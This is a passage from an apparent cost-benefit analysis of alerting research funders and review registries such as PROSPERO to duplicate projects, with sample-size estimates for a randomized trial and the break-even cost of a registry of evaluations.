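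Suppose 10% of applicants with overlapping projects would drop or substantially change them without an alert, and 30% would do so with one. The trial would need about 62 applicants in each group, or 124 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 13% of the Alignment Project's 800 or so applications overlapped with earlier projects, one round would provide 104 applicants, slightly too few. If only 2.5% did, one round would provide 20, and several funders would have to take part.

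After recording the revisions, the funder could also show the alerts to the second group, so that the trial did not lead anyone to start an avoidable duplicate. The funder could then no longer compare how many duplicates each group published, but it could still estimate a from the changed plans. It could use the matches to estimate how common overlap was among the applications, and the assessors' judgments to estimate w. Staff could estimate s by searching a random sample of applications by hand for overlaps that the software had missed.

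PROSPERO could run a similar trial much faster by turning off its similarity check for a random half of authors. The University of York counted 6,458 new records in November 2024, so a duplication rate of 13% would give about 840 duplicates in a month. The result would apply to medical reviews, but it would be the first direct measurement of how many people change their plans when they see that someone else has already registered a similar review.

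The registry of 100 costly evaluations with one member of staff costs about $1,820 per entry. With d, s and w as in the first example, it would break even if about 17.5% of teams that found an overlap dropped the repeated work because of what they saw.
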